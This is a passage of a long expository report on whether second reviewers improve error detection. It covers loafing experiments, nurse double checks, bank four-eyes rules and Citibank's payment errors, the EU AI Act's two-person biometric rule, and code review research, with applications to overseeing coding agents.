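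A low estimate from the formula is therefore not reassuring, because faults that everyone misses do not appear in the reviewers' records. Planted faults avoid this problem. If both reviewers judge the same planted faults blind, the team can use one set of results to measure what each catches alone and what they catch together. If each reviewer misses about 30%, the team would need roughly 110 planted faults to tell whether the pair misses closer to 9% or 17%. At 18 planted faults a month, that would take about six months.

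## When a second person makes both less careful

People may review less carefully in a pair than they do alone, an effect called social loafing. Someone who knows that a colleague will check the same pull request has less reason to spend another ten minutes on it, and the colleague can reason the same way. The estimates of what a second reviewer adds assume that both people review as carefully as they would alone.

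Loafing and correlated misses both weaken double review. Reviewers who loaf each catch fewer faults than they would alone, even if their misses are unrelated. Correlated misses don't reduce how many faults each reviewer catches, but the two tend to miss the same ones. Pairing a security specialist with a database specialist makes their misses coincide less often, but it doesn't remedy loafing, because it gives neither of them a reason to work harder.

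### Pairs in a simulated chemical plant

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin have run a series of experiments on loafing in checking work. Participants, mostly students, ran a simulated control room for a chemical plant. They ordered chemicals using mental arithmetic, opened and closed valves to replace coolant, and monitored an automated system. For each reaction chamber in turn, the system reported the chamber's state, such as "temperature high", and what the system was about to do. To check a report, participants had to click two buttons that revealed the raw readings.

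Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, randomly assigned 46 people to three groups. One group worked alone. The other two believed that a partner was monitoring the same system in parallel, and one of these also expected feedback on their own monitoring. People who believed they had a partner but expected no feedback made fewer checks than the other groups and were more likely to miss the automation's failures. Expecting feedback reduced the effect.

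A pair might still do better than one person even if each partner does less. The early experiments could not settle this, because people working alone checked almost everything, so a pair could hardly have done better. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) therefore counted both partners' checks together. Its 36 participants had 144 opportunities to check the system over 48 minutes.

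| | Reports checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| One member of a pair | 85 |
| Both members of a pair, counting each report once | 125 |

If both partners had checked as often as people working alone, and had skipped reports independently, they would have covered about 137. Because partners loafed, the pairs made only about half of the improvement they could have. Correlated skipping does not explain the shortfall, since two people who each checked 85 reports at random would together cover about 119, slightly fewer than the pairs did.

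The difference between 125 and 112 could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real advantage for pairs. The automation also never failed during the session, so the experiment measured how often people checked, not how many faults they caught.

The pairs did better than single participants for about the first eight minutes. After that the advantage almost disappeared, because people working alone began to check slightly more often and members of pairs slightly less. Both groups rated their motivation about equally, which suggests that a manager cannot detect loafing by asking reviewers whether they still take the work seriously.

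Cymek then tested individual feedback in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), which reports two experiments. Members of pairs who expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even the pair's combined performance was no better than that of one person working alone. Members of pairs who expected individual feedback after the session did about as well as people working alone, so their combined performance was better.

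A 25% loss does more damage when reviewers also tend to miss the same faults. This table shows the effect on reviewers who would each catch 70% of faults alone.

| | Each catches | Pair catches, misses independent | Pair catches, correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort | 70% | 91% | 83% |
| Loafing | 52.5% | 77% | 67% |

With both problems, the pair catches slightly fewer faults than one careful person. Real reviewers may loaf much less than students in an experiment, but the example shows that adding a second reviewer could reduce the number of faults caught.

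### Checking after a colleague or a robot

In the chemical-plant experiments, partners worked at the same time and could not see each other's results. But code reviewers often work one after the other, and the later reviewer can see that the earlier one has approved. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products in turn. Second checkers who could see that the first made almost no errors checked less and less often, and then missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole check alone.

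Cymek and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens when a machine does the first check. They had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Half worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly already inspected, with red marks around the defects it had found. The robot marked every defect on the first 240 boards and missed five on the last 80. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, while students working alone found 4.2.

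The images were blurred except for a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers knew where everyone had looked. Both groups uncovered about the same area in about the same time. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working after the robot kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they saw. A log showing that a reviewer opened every file would not reveal this kind of inattention.

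The low-prevalence effect or lack of practice might produce such a gap without any loafing, because each student working alone encountered 96 unmarked defects during the session, while each student working after the robot encountered only five, all near the end. The result is also close to what chance could produce, since it rests on only five defects per person. It still matters for anyone who reviews code that has passed automatic checks, because the faults that remain are also rare and unmarked.

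### Two-person crews

Adding a crew member did not prevent automation bias either. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment with 144 students, later published as *Automation bias and errors* (2000). On a simulated flight task, 48 students worked alone and 96 in two-person crews. A computer aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each crew, the pilot steered and made all the responses, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and solved multiplication problems.

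Overall, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A co-pilot made no significant difference to either number. If each person independently missed 31% of the events, a two-person crew would miss only about 0.6 of the six.

The experiment did not record how carefully each person watched, so loafing may not be the reason. Both crew members may have relied on the same aid and so missed the same events, or co-pilots may have noticed problems without speaking up. Teaching participants about these errors and how to avoid them reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but they missed as many unannounced events as before. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect.

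### Nurses who double-check medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it to a child. At a children's hospital in Sydney, trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know which doses two nurses had checked then compared the observers' records with the patients' charts to find errors.

Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. It also barred the nurses from telling each other details of the medicine, so that the second could not simply confirm what the first had said. Nurses followed this rule for 36 doses, or 1%. For 92.5%, one nurse told the other something about the answer, such as the name of the drug. For the remaining 6.5%, they left the double check incomplete or skipped it.

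Where policy required a double check, the observers recorded 72 errors per 100 doses that were double-checked and 71 per 100 that were not. The rates are high partly because any departure from the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error. After adjustment for differences between the patients, nurses and circumstances, the data were consistent with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase. Nurses did too few independent checks for the researchers to judge them.

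Double checks were optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses did them for 416. The error rate was 29 per 100 for these doses and 37 per 100 for the rest. Nurses may have asked for a check when they had a particular doubt, which gave the colleague something definite to look for. But nobody assigned the checks at random, so the nurses who asked may also have been more careful in other ways.

These results fit the idea that two people can make each other less careful, but they do not prove it, because nobody measured each nurse's effort. A nurse who hears the name and dose of a drug before looking at the label may look carefully and still see what they expect. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, also found practical obstacles, such as interruptions, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. It notes that junior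 nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. Education combined with visual reminders improved adherence, as did regular feedback and barcode-based audits. But studies often measure adherence by whether someone documented a second check, which does not show that the check was independent.

Nurses' double checks can be superficial even in an exercise. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, staff carried out a median of only one of the seven steps of a double check. Double checking did better in a small randomised simulation, where 7 of 21 pairs of nurses noticed a deliberate error when both checked, compared with 2 of 22 when only one did. But some second nurses in that simulation wrongly reassured a colleague who had raised a concern.

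Two broader reviews found little evidence that double checks work. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2019) found too little evidence that double-checking medicines reduces errors, according to Zhao and colleagues. Outside healthcare, *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) found nine studies, and in none of them did two people detect errors better than one. Three of the nine dealt with chemical manufacturing and probably overlap with the Berlin experiments, so the review adds less independent evidence than it seems to.

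### Loafing and the gains in breast screening

In English breast screening, second readers accounted for 8.9% of the cancers found, which appears to contradict these results. But if expecting a second reading made first readers catch about 9% fewer cancers than they would have alone, the second readers only found what the first readers would otherwise have caught, and double reading added nothing. That loss is much smaller than the 25% loss from loafing in Cymek's experiments.

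The screening records cannot rule this out, because every woman had at least two readers. But the records do show which reader flagged which cancer, and in Cymek's experiments the loafing disappeared when people expected feedback on their own performance. Radiologists also know that a woman can die if they miss her cancer. They therefore probably loaf less than the students did, though nobody knows whether their loafing is below 9%.

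### Teams that did not loaf

People sometimes work harder in a team than alone. Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues, in *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*, reanalysed 302,576 swims from individual and relay races and found evidence of extra effort in the relays. A relay swimmer has teammates who depend on the result and usually gets an individual time, so a slow swim is easy to spot. A reviewer whose approval is recorded only as part of a joint verdict has neither incentive. In *In field settings group members (often) show effort gains*, Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues argue that psychologists came to see loafing as almost inevitable partly because they studied it mainly in laboratories.

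Loafing does not always appear in the laboratory either. Cymek and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis in which people filled gift bags with cotton balls, alone or with a human or robot partner. Participants were equally fast and accurate in all three conditions, although those with a robot tended to report making less effort.

Experiments on students could exaggerate loafing because the students have nothing at stake. No real chemical plant overheats if they skip a check, and they will probably never work with their partner again. A professional reviewer has a reputation to protect and may have to repair any damage from a missed error.

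They could also understate it, because participants know that researchers are studying them and stop after an hour or two. According to Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, the researchers behind the circuit-board experiment expect motivation to fall much more in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. People also tend to loaf more when their partner performs well and when both do the same work, and both conditions are common in code review.

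### Individual feedback

Individual feedback has the best evidence of any remedy for loafing, since it reduced loafing in the 2013 experiment and restored the advantage of pairs in Cymek's. In both, merely expecting feedback later changed how people worked. A team can therefore tell reviewers in advance that each of them will privately see which planted faults they caught and missed, whatever their partner did. The feedback should also include false alarms. It does not need to be precise enough to rank reviewers, which would take years of data for code review.

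Telling people they are accountable may not be enough. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly simulated flights and made some of them formally accountable for their performance. This had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Feedback on particular faults is at least harder to ignore than a general statement that everyone is responsible.

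### Blind reviews and separate responsibilities

In the Dutch screening programme, blind pairs caught more cancers than informed ones. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people look for misrouted trains in pairs, and similarly found that those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. They compared two kinds of pair, so the result does not show that either was better than one person.

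Blinding alone does not stop loafing, however. The partners in the 2016 experiment sat behind partitions, were not allowed to talk and did not learn what the other had found, but just knowing they had a partner made them check less than people working alone. A team should therefore combine blind reviews with individual feedback. It could also assign some items to a single reviewer without telling reviewers which ones, so that they have to treat every item as if nobody else will check it. None of these experiments tested that arrangement.

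Another option is to make one person responsible for each part of an item. For a pull request, one reviewer might answer for access rights and the other for database changes. *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997) offers some indirect support for this. It found that a person's position in a chain of checks can strengthen or obscure accountability, and that accountable people worked longer and more accurately. But if each reviewer looks only at their own part, each part gets only one review. To keep the second opinion, both should judge the whole change, and each should also have to explain any fault missed in their own part.

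Reviewers can also check the same change in different ways. One could read the code while the other runs it with awkward inputs. Neither can assume that the other has done their job, and a fault that is hard to see in the code may be obvious in the output. This should reduce both loafing and correlated misses, but none of these experiments tested it directly, since both members of the two-person flight crews watched the same instruments.

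### Testing a team for loafing

A team can test whether its reviewers loaf by randomly assigning some items to one reviewer and others to a blind pair, and telling reviewers which are which. It then compares the share of planted faults each person catches alone and in a pair. Loafing lowers that share in pairs, whereas correlated misses leave it unchanged.

Detecting a fall from 70% to 52.5% takes about 118 verdicts on planted faults in each condition. That requires 118 faults for single reviewers but only about 59 for pairs, because each fault shown to a pair yields two verdicts. A team that plants 18 faults a month would need almost ten months to plant all 177, or somewhat longer because two verdicts on the same fault are not fully independent. Reviewers should not expect individual feedback until the test is over, because expecting it could remove the loafing the team is trying to measure.

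## Two-person approval rules in banking and in AI law

Under a four-eyes rule, an action takes effect only after a second person approves it. Banks enforce this rule in software and seldom let staff decide whether a payment needs a second person's review.

Suppose a customer asks a bank to pay $50,000 to a supplier. One employee enters the amount, the supplier's account number and the date. The payment waits in a queue until another employee compares it with the customer's instruction and approves or rejects it. The software records who entered the payment and blocks that person from approving it. If anyone edits the payment later, it goes back into the queue, because otherwise the first employee could change the account number after the second had approved it. Some banks require a third person for certain payments. But the software can only tell logins apart, so an employee who knows a colleague's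 password can both enter and approve a payment.

Banks use two-person approval both to stop theft and to catch honest mistakes, and evidence that it works for one purpose doesn't show that it works for the other. An approver who hardly looks at the screen will miss a wrong amount but may still deter a thief, who can't be sure that today's payment will go unchecked. A careful approver who is working with the thief will catch typing errors but let the theft pass. The experiments on loafing dealt with mistakes, so they provide little evidence about theft.

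### Two mistaken payments at Citigroup

In August 2020, Citibank was handling $1.8 billion of loans to the cosmetics company Revlon and had to pass on $7.8 million of interest to the lenders. According to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), the bank's loan software, Flexcube, could process the transaction only if staff entered it as though Revlon were repaying the loans in full. To keep the principal (the sum originally lent) inside the bank, they had to send it to an internal "wash account".

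The transaction required one person to enter it, a second to check it and a third to give final approval. The trial court found that all three believed it was enough to put the wash account in the "principal" field. According to the software's manual, they also had to put it in two other fields, "front" and "fund".

The screen seemed to confirm their mistake. A screenshot in the ruling, which Lowenstein's *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan* discusses, shows the principal apparently going to an internal account. The system gave a final warning that funds would leave the bank, but it did not include an amount, and the interest was leaving the bank too.

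Citibank sent the lenders about $894 million of its own money on top of the interest and discovered the error the next day. It recovered about $385 million, according to Midpage's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2022), a summary of the appeal. A judge ruled in 2021 that the lenders who had not returned the money could keep it, and an appeals court overturned that decision in 2022.

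Greater vigilance might not have prevented this error, because the three people shared a false belief about the software. A fourth person with the same training and screen could easily have shared it. It would probably have helped more if a line on the screen had shown that about $900 million was going to leave the bank instead of $7.8 million.

Citigroup's other well-known error was much easier to see. In April 2024, the bank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion, almost three-quarters of the world's annual economic output, when it meant to credit $280. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a syndicated Financial Times report, describes how it happened. A sanctions filter had stopped four small transactions for an account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system, so the technology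 team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The screen's amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros, and the employee did not delete them.

A second official, whose job was to check the transaction, approved it for processing the next morning. Public accounts describe the screen on which the first employee typed the amount, but not what the second official saw. The official overlooked an absurd number if the screen showed the full amount, but if it showed only a summary or a string of digits without commas, the bank had made the check unnecessarily hard.

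A third employee caught the error 90 minutes after the payment was posted, and the bank reversed it several hours later. CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account* reports the same sequence of checks. The third employee had noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, and so was looking at the payment's effect rather than the form. No money left the bank, and Citigroup said its other controls would have stopped any from leaving.

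A team that oversees agents could copy this arrangement by having one person approve the command and another compare the files or accounts before and after it runs. The second check comes too late to prevent a mistake the team cannot undo, as Citibank found when some of Revlon's lenders refused to return the money.

### Why two failures do not give a failure rate

These cases show that two or three people can all approve a huge mistake, but not how often this happens, because a wrong payment that the second person rejects seldom makes the news.

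Citigroup counted 10 "near misses" of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 the year before, according to an internal report that The Irish Times also describes. A near miss is a payment of the wrong amount that the bank recovered. The count does not measure how well the approval process works, because 10 failures would fit a process that caught 10 out of 20 wrong payments as well as one that caught 9,990 out of 10,000. The fall from 13 to 10 could easily be due to chance. Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so there are no comprehensive public figures for comparing one bank with another.

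A bank could get a rough hit rate from its own records by counting the wrong payments that approvers sent back and those found later. This would miss errors nobody noticed, so a test with planted errors would be more reliable.

### Bribery experiments

To steal from a bank with a working four-eyes rule, an employee has to deceive or recruit an approver. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by an association of fraud examiners, covers 2,402 investigated cases of fraud by people against the organisations they worked for. The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone and $324,000 when three or more took part. This gap does not prove that accomplices increase losses, because bigger schemes may need more people.

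Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested whether adding a second decision-maker reduces corruption. The experiment had 192 participants, and its instructions never mentioned bribery. One participant, the briber, could offer up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official could reject the offer or keep the money. An official who kept it could then do the briber a favour worth 16 units, at a cost of 4 units to the official and 24 to the "public". The public's loss fell either on other participants or on a donation to Doctors without Borders.

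In some groups, two officials decided together, first choosing separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. If that didn't settle it, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

With one official, 25% of the possible corrupt deals succeeded. With two, 47% succeeded when each received the full bribe and 42% when they shared it. If two officials had each independently agreed to a random quarter of the deals, both would have agreed to only about 6%. The officials influenced each other, so the power to block a deal was of little use. Schikora's analysis of their messages suggests that arguments about profit displaced concern for the public.

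The result does not mean that a bank should go back to single approvals. Schikora's measure also counts a deal as failed if the official keeps the bribe and does nothing in return, which is still dishonest. The same people played together for ten rounds, so an official who returned favours could expect more bribes. Pairs may have returned favours more reliably because they were better at seeing this, not because they were more easily tempted. Both officials also received an offer automatically, whereas a thief in a bank has to approach the approver first and risks being reported.

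Other experiments have given different results. *Do two bribe less than one* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) put the second person on the briber's side. This made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. In another laboratory experiment, a second official reduced corruption because the briber was less sure how large a bribe would be accepted. The benefit disappeared when a go-between knew the lowest bribe that would work.

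These experiments differ too much from bank payments, and even more from code review, to predict how much fraud a second approver would prevent. But they do give a reason to avoid permanent pairs. Software can assign each payment to a random approver after the first employee has entered it, so that a thief can't arrange the approval beforehand. A team worried that a member might misuse an agent could assign approvers for dangerous agent actions the same way.

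### Compulsory leave

Some frauds need constant attention from the person committing them. An employee who has stolen from one customer's account may cover the gap with money from a second customer, then cover that gap from a third. If the employee is away, nobody makes the next transfer, and a colleague may open a letter from a customer about a wrong balance.

In its *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996, last revised in October 2025), the US Federal Reserve expects banks to keep employees in sensitive positions, such as trading and wire transfers, away from their work for at least two consecutive weeks. The absence should be long enough for all pending transactions to clear, and another employee must process the absent person's daily work.

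The bank must also cut off remote access and prevent colleagues from carrying out the absent employee's instructions, so that the employee can't continue a fraud while away. A bank may move an employee to other duties instead of requiring a holiday, and smaller banks may rotate duties continuously. Managers can grant exceptions, but they should document them and inform the internal auditors. According to the Federal Reserve's cover letter, the guidance followed large trading losses from illegal activities.

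The Reserve Bank of India's *Mandatory Leave for Employees Posted in Sensitive Positions or Areas of Operation* (2021) requires at least ten consecutive working days of leave every year, without advance notice to the employee. The Reserve Bank's consolidated rules of November 2025 keep compulsory leave and require each bank's board to approve a list of the positions it covers. An employee who knows the date can hide evidence beforehand or postpone a risky transfer, so unannounced leave should expose more wrongdoing, though it also makes family holidays harder to plan.

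Organisations that used job rotation or compulsory leave had a 49% lower median loss from fraud in the 2026 data, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. This is only an association, although the accounting firm calls it a reduction. Organisations that insist on leave probably have other good controls too. The study includes only frauds that somebody found and investigated, so it cannot show how many frauds compulsory leave prevented. ACFE also lists refusal to take holidays as a warning sign, though plenty of honest people dislike taking them. The median loss in cases with this sign was $250,000, compared with $104,000 for all cases.

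A reviewer's leave can expose mistakes as well as theft, and the prospect of it may make reviewers more careful, as the prospect of a successor did for the Argentine loan officers. At a bank, unfinished transactions and angry customers will reach the substitute without anyone searching for them, but an approved agent command may leave no such trace. The substitute would have to re-read a sample of the absent reviewer's past approvals, perhaps 50, with the verdicts hidden.

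Two weeks of leave is about 4% of a year, but most reviewers take at least that much holiday anyway. The main added burdens are the time spent re-reading and the disruption if the leave comes without notice.

### Two people for a biometric match

The European Union's AI Act contains a two-person rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. An example is a shop's camera system that compares visitors' faces with photographs of people it has banned. According to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the rule does not cover systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner.

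Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14* bars an organisation using a remote biometric identification system from acting on an identification until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities need not follow the rule where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception could remove the second check where a mistaken match might lead to an arrest.

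The rule does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed its start by 16 months to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then comes under the rule only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

Both checkers have to confirm a match, so either can stop a wrong one. Suppose the cameras in a chain of shops produce 1,000 matches, of which 100 are correct, and each checker confirms 90% of the correct matches and 20% of the wrong ones.

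| | Wrong matches confirmed | Correct matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 180 | 90 |
| Two checkers, verdicts independent | 36 | 81 |
| Two checkers, correlation 0.4 | about 94 | about 85 |

A second checker protects many innocent customers from wrong matches but also rejects a few correct ones. If the checkers' verdicts have a correlation of 0.4, more than twice as many wrong matches get past both as when the verdicts are independent. The two may agree because the photograph is poor, because both trust the system, or because the second person copies the first.

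The Act does not clearly require anyone to prevent such copying. *Recital 73*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the lawmakers' explanation of the rule, which helps courts interpret it but is not binding. Under the recital, one of the two people may be the person operating the system, and it could be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically. The rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. The recital does not mention hiding the first verdict from the second person.

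"Separately" therefore most plausibly means that each person must make and record their own verification. It would be hard to argue that one person can confirm a match for both. A court might also reject a second confirmation made half a second after the first, since the article requires the person to verify the match, not just record agreement. But a second checker who can see that a colleague has already confirmed the match could probably satisfy the rule by examining the images and confirming it too.

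An organisation that wants two independent opinions should go further and hide the first checker's verdict from the second. In English breast screening, second readers seemed to copy the first reader's decision to recall a patient when they could see it. The software could also withhold the system's confidence score until both checkers have answered, and occasionally show them photographs of two different people who look alike. If either checker confirms one of these false matches, the software should block any action against the person wrongly identified.

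Article 14 requires two people only for these biometric systems. Other high-risk AI systems need effective human oversight, but the article sets no minimum number of reviewers for them. An organisation that uses agents to make payments or change code therefore cannot rely on Article 14(5) to determine when a second person is needed. It also has to decide whether someone who instructed an agent may approve the result. If that person's approval is enough, the software may list both the agent and its user as contributors, although only one human has looked at the work.

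## Code review: how many reviewers and which ones

Most software teams have someone other than the author check a change before it takes effect, and they usually decide for themselves how many reviewers to use. Coding agents' work goes through the same process, so research on code review is the closest existing evidence on how to oversee them.

After finishing a change, a programmer uploads it with a summary and a description of how they tested it. The review tool marks the added and removed lines and shows the results of automatic tests. Reviewers comment on particular lines, and the programmer replies or revises the code, until someone approves or rejects the change.

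One approval is a common minimum. At Meta, one approval is enough to move a change towards release, according to *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023). Google requires a review of every change to its Chrome browser. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) says that Chrome's practices mirror those inside Google. A change's author invites reviewers and can merge the change once they are satisfied, so the number of reviewers depends partly on whom the author asks.

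When a person writes the code, one approval means that at least two people have thought about it. If an agent writes the code and the person who assigned the task has not read it, one approval means that only one person has. To keep the same protection, the team has to make the person who assigned the task read the code properly or add a second reviewer.

### One, two or four reviewers

The best experiment on the number of reviewers took place in the 1990s at Lucent Technologies, where developers were building a compiler for telephone-switching software. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, randomly assigned teams of one, two or four reviewers to pieces of code averaging about 300 lines. They drew the reviewers at random from 11 experienced developers. Each reviewer studied the code alone, then met the author and any other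 reviewers to agree on a list of defects. The experiment covered 88 inspections over 18 months.

Teams of two found more defects than single reviewers, but teams of four found no more than teams of two. Working hours rose with the number of reviewers. Two separate teams reviewed some of the code, but two one-person teams found about as many defects as one team of two.

The result for single reviewers comes from only seven inspections, because the project stopped using single reviewers when they seemed to do badly. Stopping after poor early results tends to make a method look worse than it is. Porter and colleagues also accepted a 10% risk of reporting a difference where there was none, twice the usual level. The comparison between two and four reviewers used 26 and 13 inspections, so it could have missed a modest advantage for larger teams.

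Four reviewers did no better, which is surprising because two people studying the same code seldom reported the same defect. Porter and colleagues suspect that larger meetings rejected more of what individuals had found, perhaps including some real defects. A typical piece of code yielded only three or four real defects, so two reviewers had few chances to find the same one, and the lack of overlap does not show that their misses were independent.

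Only 13% of the points reviewers noted before the meeting were defects that affected how the program worked. About half were false alarms, and most of the rest concerned style and readability. Porter and colleagues suggested leaving style and readability to automatic tools, which would give reviewers more time to look for real defects without adding anyone to the team.

Security flaws are particularly hard for a single reviewer to find. When researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, none of them found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also reported more false ones, so they probably differed partly in how readily they flagged things. The experiment did not compare teams of different sizes, so it does not show how many reviewers would be enough.

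### Records from real projects

Studies of project records cover far more code than Porter's experiment, but nobody assigned the reviewers at random. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) examined four releases of three large open-source projects and counted the defects that developers fixed in each component in the six months after release. They estimated up to five additional defects in components with little participation in review, where, for example, reviewers approved changes without discussion. They estimated up to two additional defects in components where many changes had skipped review, but this link was significant in only two of the four releases.

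Krutauz and colleagues tried to reproduce the link using the data on one of these projects, Qt, and new data on Chrome. The results varied from release to release and depended on which other variables the models included. Models without any review measures explained the defects as well as models with them, or better. Their analysis suggests that the link is indirect, because files with many past defects tend to have both more later defects and more changes that nobody discussed. A manager who saw only the missing discussions and the later defects could wrongly conclude that one had caused the other.

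Studies have linked flawed code both to having fewer reviewers and to having more. *On The Effect Of Code Review On Code Smells* (2019) cites research by Bavota and Russo in which changes with few reviewers were more likely to introduce defects. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) found that in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, files reviewed by more developers were more likely to be vulnerable.

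Both patterns could arise even if extra reviewers made no difference. Authors may ask more people to review code that worries them, which would make extra reviewers look harmful. But small changes may also attract more reviewers, as *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports. Small changes have less room for defects, which would make extra reviewers look useful.

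Another analysis of Chromium avoided part of this problem by starting from known security issues, 114 that reviewers had raised and 71 that they had missed. It gave early evidence that reviews by more than two people were more successful. But some of the extra reviewers may have joined because someone had already raised a security concern.

Porter's small experiment is therefore better evidence about the number of reviewers than these much larger studies. It gives some support for using two reviewers instead of one, but little for using more than two.

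### Less attention to later files

Two reviewers may both run out of attention in the same part of a change. Popular review tools list files alphabetically, and most reviewers start with the first. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) had 106 people, mostly software developers, review a change of five short files without telling them it contained two planted defects. One defect denied some customers a discount they were due, and the other, a missing "break" command, added a second shipping charge to British orders. Each participant saw one defect in the first file and the other in the last, and the researchers randomized which came first.

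| | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Chance does not easily explain the difference for the missing discount, but it could explain the one for the missing "break". Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three-quarters still said a defect's position had not affected their ability to find it, so asking reviewers whether they tire towards the end of a change is unlikely to help.

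Fregnan and colleagues also found that, in real pull requests from 138 projects, files shown later received fewer comments, even after controlling for the number of changed lines and whether a file contained tests. They suggest first showing the files most likely to cause problems. An agent's user could also tell the reviewer which file to start with.

A second reviewer could start with the last file, but the gain would probably be small. Suppose the chance of finding the missing discount falls evenly from 61% in the first file to 36% in the fifth, and the two reviewers' misses are otherwise unrelated. They would catch about 73% of such defects if both started with the first file and 74% if one started with the last.

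Long changes also take more time than many reviewers give them. Krutauz and colleagues counted a review as rushed if it went faster than 200 lines an hour, and Lucent's developers generally reviewed no more than 300 lines in a session of up to two hours. At 200 lines an hour, a ten-minute review covers about 33 lines, and a 900-line change takes four and a half hours. These speeds are working conventions, so a team should not treat them as precise limits.

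### Choosing the reviewer

Many review tools suggest reviewers. People who have worked on the same files before are likely to understand them, but choosing reviewers this way leaves the same few people doing most of the reviewing. Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023) found in *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* that the busiest 20% of reviewers did 75% to 84% of the work in the projects they studied.

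This also makes a project vulnerable when people leave. Mirsaeedi and Rigby (2020), in *Mitigating Turnover with Code Review Recommendation*, used past projects to simulate what would have happened if a tool had chosen different reviewers. Choosing reviewers by file ownership increased the number of "files at risk", which too few people know well for the project to withstand a departure, by up to 65%. The number fell by 29% when the tool favoured people who would learn from the review and were likely to stay, but the reviewers' expertise also fell by 26%.

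Their compromise, a tool called Sofia, suggests an expert unless the change involves a file that too few people know. In that case, it suggests someone who would learn from the review. In the simulation, this reduced files at risk by 28% and raised expertise by 6%, with almost no extra work for the core team. Hajari and colleagues added workload to the calculation. Their version reduced files at risk by the same amount and made the workload 12% less concentrated, but raised expertise by only 3%.

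A team can also keep the expert and add a learner. *The Cost vs the Benefit of Adding an Extra Code Reviewer* reports simulations in which one tool added a reviewer to 1.9% of pull requests and reduced the number of files at risk by 42%. Another tool added a reviewer to 16.6% of pull requests and reduced that number by 82%. The first tool achieved about half the reduction with about a ninth of the extra reviews.

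Spreading knowledge matters more when agents write the code, because nobody on the team learns the code by writing it. If the reviewer doesn't learn how it works either, the next reviewer will have no expert to ask. These simulations measured who would know the code but not how many defects reviewers would catch, and they could not show whether people would accept the suggestions.

Rigby and colleagues ran a randomised test at Meta, with 28,000 code authors, of a tool that suggested reviewers and gave some preference to less busy ones. Authors chose the less busy person when that person had reasonable expertise, but often passed over the top suggestion for someone who knew the code better. Meta adopted the tool anyway because it had reduced some reviewers' workload without slowing reviews.

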